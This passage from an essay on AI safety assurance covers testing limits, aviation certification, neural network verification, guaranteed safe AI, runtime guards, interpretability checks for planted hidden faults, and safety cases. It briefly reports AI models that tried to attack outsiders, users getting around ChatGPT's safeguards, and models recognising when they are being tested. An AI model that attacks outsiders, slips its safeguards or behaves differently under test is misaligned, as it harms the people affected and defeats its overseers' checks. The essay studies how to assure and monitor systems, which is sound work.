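Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because no two projects are exactly alike and nobody knows how to measure the similarity of two pieces of software. A team that has built a good automatic landing system may or may not build good flight controls. Assuming similarity is even less justified for language models, since Mythos 5 and its successor differed by a factor of 200 in how often they tried to attack outsiders.

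Someone also has to confirm that the earlier systems met their targets. To be 90% sure of its agent from the formula alone, the company would need eight earlier versions that each leaked on fewer than one in 100 million requests. Confirming this for one version takes 300 million requests without a leak, or ten months of traffic, so confirming all eight would take more than six years. This would shorten the company's test of the one-in-a-million claim by about two days of traffic.

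### Why people trust aviation software

Authorities approve airliner software without anyone having shown statistically that it fails less than once in a billion hours. As Levy and Perl explain, engineers first work out how critical each function is, which determines how often it may fail. The DO-178 standard then prescribes a development process that lets them trace every part of the program back to a requirement.

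Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers have to show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm. The last check matters because a program that needs a few trigonometric functions usually comes with a whole library of others.

This work is meant to give engineers confidence that few or no faults remain, and testing can then build on that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident that there are no faults, a test without failures supports further use for about ten times the length of the test. A test of 10,000 hours would then justify 100,000 hours of flying, which might cover the first year, when few aircraft are in service. Experience from that year helps to justify the next. Koopman criticises this step-by-step expansion when it relies only on tests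 and experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence.

The belief is still a judgement, not a measurement. Aviation's safety record supports it, but that record comes from programs that engineers can read and explain. A developer can document a language model's data, training and tests just as carefully, but the documents won't show why the model gives a particular answer.

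### Proving what a small network will do

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody would think to test. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a large table, then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe 45 such networks, each with 300 neurons. A network receives the distance between the aircraft, their speeds and two angles, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to a strong right turn.

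The method in *Reluplex* (2017) can prove statements about such a network, typically ones like "the network always advises a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching". Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In each case, a simple linear equation describes the neuron. The program searches for an input that would make the statement false, trying both cases for different neurons. If no combination of cases allows such an input, the statement is true for every input in the range.

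With two cases for each neuron, a network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when it has to, so it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools. But *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the exponential growth in cases limits the size of network this kind of method can handle. Levy and Perl report that an exact calculation of how often small disturbances cause errors took hours for networks of this size and did not finish within a 24-hour limit for slightly larger ones.

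Tools have improved since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an annual contest whose tasks now include much larger image-recognition networks. A task might be to determine whether small changes to one particular image can change the network's answer, which is far narrower than determining whether the network recognises pedestrians. ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Some of the language models in the studies of shared errors had 405 billion adjustable numbers, compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network.

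### What the proof leaves out

Advice to turn prevents a collision only if the aircraft then gets out of the way, and a proof about one piece of advice doesn't cover what the network will advise a second later. Bak and Tran therefore checked whole flights. They started with the two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, then worked backwards second by second to see whether the system's advice could have led there from a safe distance. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite.

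Bak and Tran also made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. They still found flights in which an aircraft that followed the original networks' advice, without rounding, came within 500 feet of the other. These networks were an early prototype, and Bak and Tran proved that the rounded version was safe under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's speed. But the single-step statements that researchers had studied for years were not enough to show that the system prevents collisions.

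Proofs about a network can also fail for technical reasons. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to a boundary can get different answers on different software. The tools may have bugs too, and the contest awards ten points for a correct result but deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that learning a proof is wrong doesn't reveal the true failure rate, which could be anything from very low to very high.

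In 1993, they thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems. The customer-service company's database rule fits that description much better than its language model does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the outside world in the proof. The approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least calculates a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

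Dalrymple and colleagues argue that sufficiently dangerous systems need evidence beyond testing because testers can always miss something. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

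One objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Engineers can also allow for what they don't know, for example by requiring the proof to hold for a set of actions a person might take instead of predicting which one they will take.

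Any remaining error in the world model still limits what a proof can guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proved property holds in the real world for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If the company's world model could be wrong on one request in a million, even a perfect proof would guarantee only a 37% chance of getting through a day of a million requests without a leak. For a stronger guarantee, the company would need evidence that its world model is wrong less often, and much of that evidence would have to come from observing real requests.

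Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of bugs. This did not prove that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

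Dickson also considers the most worrying threats too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Even with a proof about a chatbot, users can't check that the system they are connected to is the one in the proof.

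One commenter called part of this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The commenter has a point, since such a machine might only have to compare sequences with a list, which is far easier than predicting biology. But it would not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

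Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, also replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start. An untrusted AI could then supply a design and a proof, and a trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

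Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of people with doctorates by 2026. AI systems have since passed that level, so finding proofs is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. Writing the specification is still hard. Another commenter asked how anyone would specify that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server.

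The company can specify that its database never releases another customer's record, and proving this would be valuable. But it cannot write a complete specification for "never tell a customer anything harmful". In a report revised in 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby still called proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for AI safety work.

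### What a guard has to perceive

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple guards that check an AI component's behaviour while it runs and take over if it breaks a safety rule. Suppose an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft that can do no harm as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can track the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Engineers can analyse both of these systems, so they don't need to trust the AI at all.

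A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to detect where other people are. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its radar had detected the victim 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept switching its classification between vehicle, unidentified object and bicycle, so it never correctly predicted the victim's path. Even a guard with a perfect rule for avoiding pedestrians would have failed if it had relied on the same software to find them.

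Engineers can give the guard simpler sensors of its own, as in automatic emergency braking. Such a guard is easier to analyse but misses more hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the American Automobile Association found current emergency brakes somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A simple guard may also brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could safely drive over.

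Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second AI system, with different software and perhaps different sensors, that intervenes early and gently. Engineers can't prove much about it, but it should make the crude brake act less often. Sometimes a company can simplify the task instead. A driverless shuttle bus on a closed track, for example, doesn't need to recognise cyclists.

The company's database rule only has to identify who has logged in. Even so, if someone logs in with a stolen password, the rule will work as designed and still release the real customer's data. A guard against insulting or misleading replies would have to process language, so it would probably be another language model, which could make the same errors as the model it checks.

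### Looking inside the model

Srivastava's lower bound shows that testers can't always tell a safe model from a dangerous one by looking only at outputs. Inspecting the models' internals might help, because two models that follow different rules must differ somewhere inside.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives a toy example of a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers then proved that this program adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The proof covers the Python program, so it applies to the network only if the translation is accurate. For a task this simple, engineers could avoid that doubt by using the program instead of the network.

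Nobody can yet translate a whole language model in this way. Researchers can read some things from a model's internal activity, such as whether it represents a claim as true or its situation as a test. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but think it is still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

An imperfect inspection can still be useful if testers know how often it is wrong. To measure this, they could train some models to have a known hidden fault, mix them with sound models, and ask inspectors to pick out the faulty ones. Suppose the inspectors find all 20 faulty models but also raise a false alarm on 5% of the sound ones. Finding all 20 shows, at 95% confidence, only that they miss fewer than about 14% of such faults.

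An assessor who gives the customer-service agent a 1% chance of having a hidden fault can then lower this to about one in 670 after a clean inspection, even with the 14% miss rate. Output tests that never trigger the fault would leave the chance at 1%, however many the company ran. Inspection can therefore provide evidence about faults that output tests don't trigger, though in this example it lowers the chance only by a factor of about seven.

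Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, as with leaks. The developer also has to keep the inspection method out of training, just like the leak detector.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy of claims, in which the smaller claims together imply one main claim at the top. Evidence such as tests, proofs or measurements supports each claim at the bottom. A critic can challenge each claim separately.

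The company could build its safety case on the earlier argument for the one-in-a-million claim, which combined a proof covering 99.9% of requests with 3,000 failure-free tests on the rest. That argument depends on all the claims in this table.

| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The database rule withholds other customers' data | A proof | The specification leaves out one kind of record |
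| The live system uses the rule that engineers proved | A check at every release | Someone later changes a setting |
| The rule covers at least 99.9% of requests | Traffic logs | The mix of requests changes |
| The agent leaks on fewer than one in 1,000 of the others | 3,000 clean tests | Many of the tests are nearly identical |
| The grader notices leaks | Planted leaks | Real leaks look different |

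If each of five claims has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 5%.

The company can keep checking some of the claims after release. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If it repeatedly comes closer, part of its safety case is wrong, even if it hasn't hurt anyone. Similarly, the company can count how often the database gives the agent another customer's data. If this happens on more than 0.1% of requests, the argument no longer holds, and the company can find out before a customer sees a leak.

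### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case gives a failure rate on the assumption that its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that for very low rates, the chance of a flawed argument can matter more than the rate itself. If *X* is a failure and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

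Suppose a safety case claims a failure rate of one in a billion. An assessor gives the argument a 1% chance of being wrong and thinks the true rate would then be one in 100,000. The overall rate is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (10⁻⁵ × 0.01) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that lowered the claimed rate to one in a trillion would change the total by only about 1%.

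Doubt about an argument that a system's failure rate is one in a billion almost always raises the estimate. If the argument is wrong, the true rate could be lower by at most one in a billion, but it could be higher by much more.

A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. None of these figures measures how often safety cases fail, but they all concern work by people who had good reasons to be careful.

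Ord and colleagues also discuss a safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Physicists had calculated that the chance of the collider producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would mean a 0.3% chance that the calculation was wrong.

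Part of the argument was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was right as far as anyone knows, although the argument for it was flawed.

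A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the first, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. In the example above, the overall failure rate then falls to about two in a billion. But the two arguments can share mistakes, for example if both rely on the same traffic logs. If the second is wrong in a tenth of the cases where the first is, the rate falls only to about 11 in a billion.

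Failure-free use also helps. If the argument were wrong and the true rate were one in 100,000, the agent would have about a one-in-22,000 chance of handling a million requests without a failure. After one clean day, an assessor could almost rule out that rate. The worst remaining possibility is a true rate of about one in a million, at which the agent could easily have gone a day without failing. If the assessor puts the whole 1% doubt on that rate, the overall rate after the clean day is about one in 210 million. This calculation assumes that a flaw in the argument would show up in ordinary traffic. If the flaw concerns a situation that has not arisen yet, the million clean requests provide no evidence about it.
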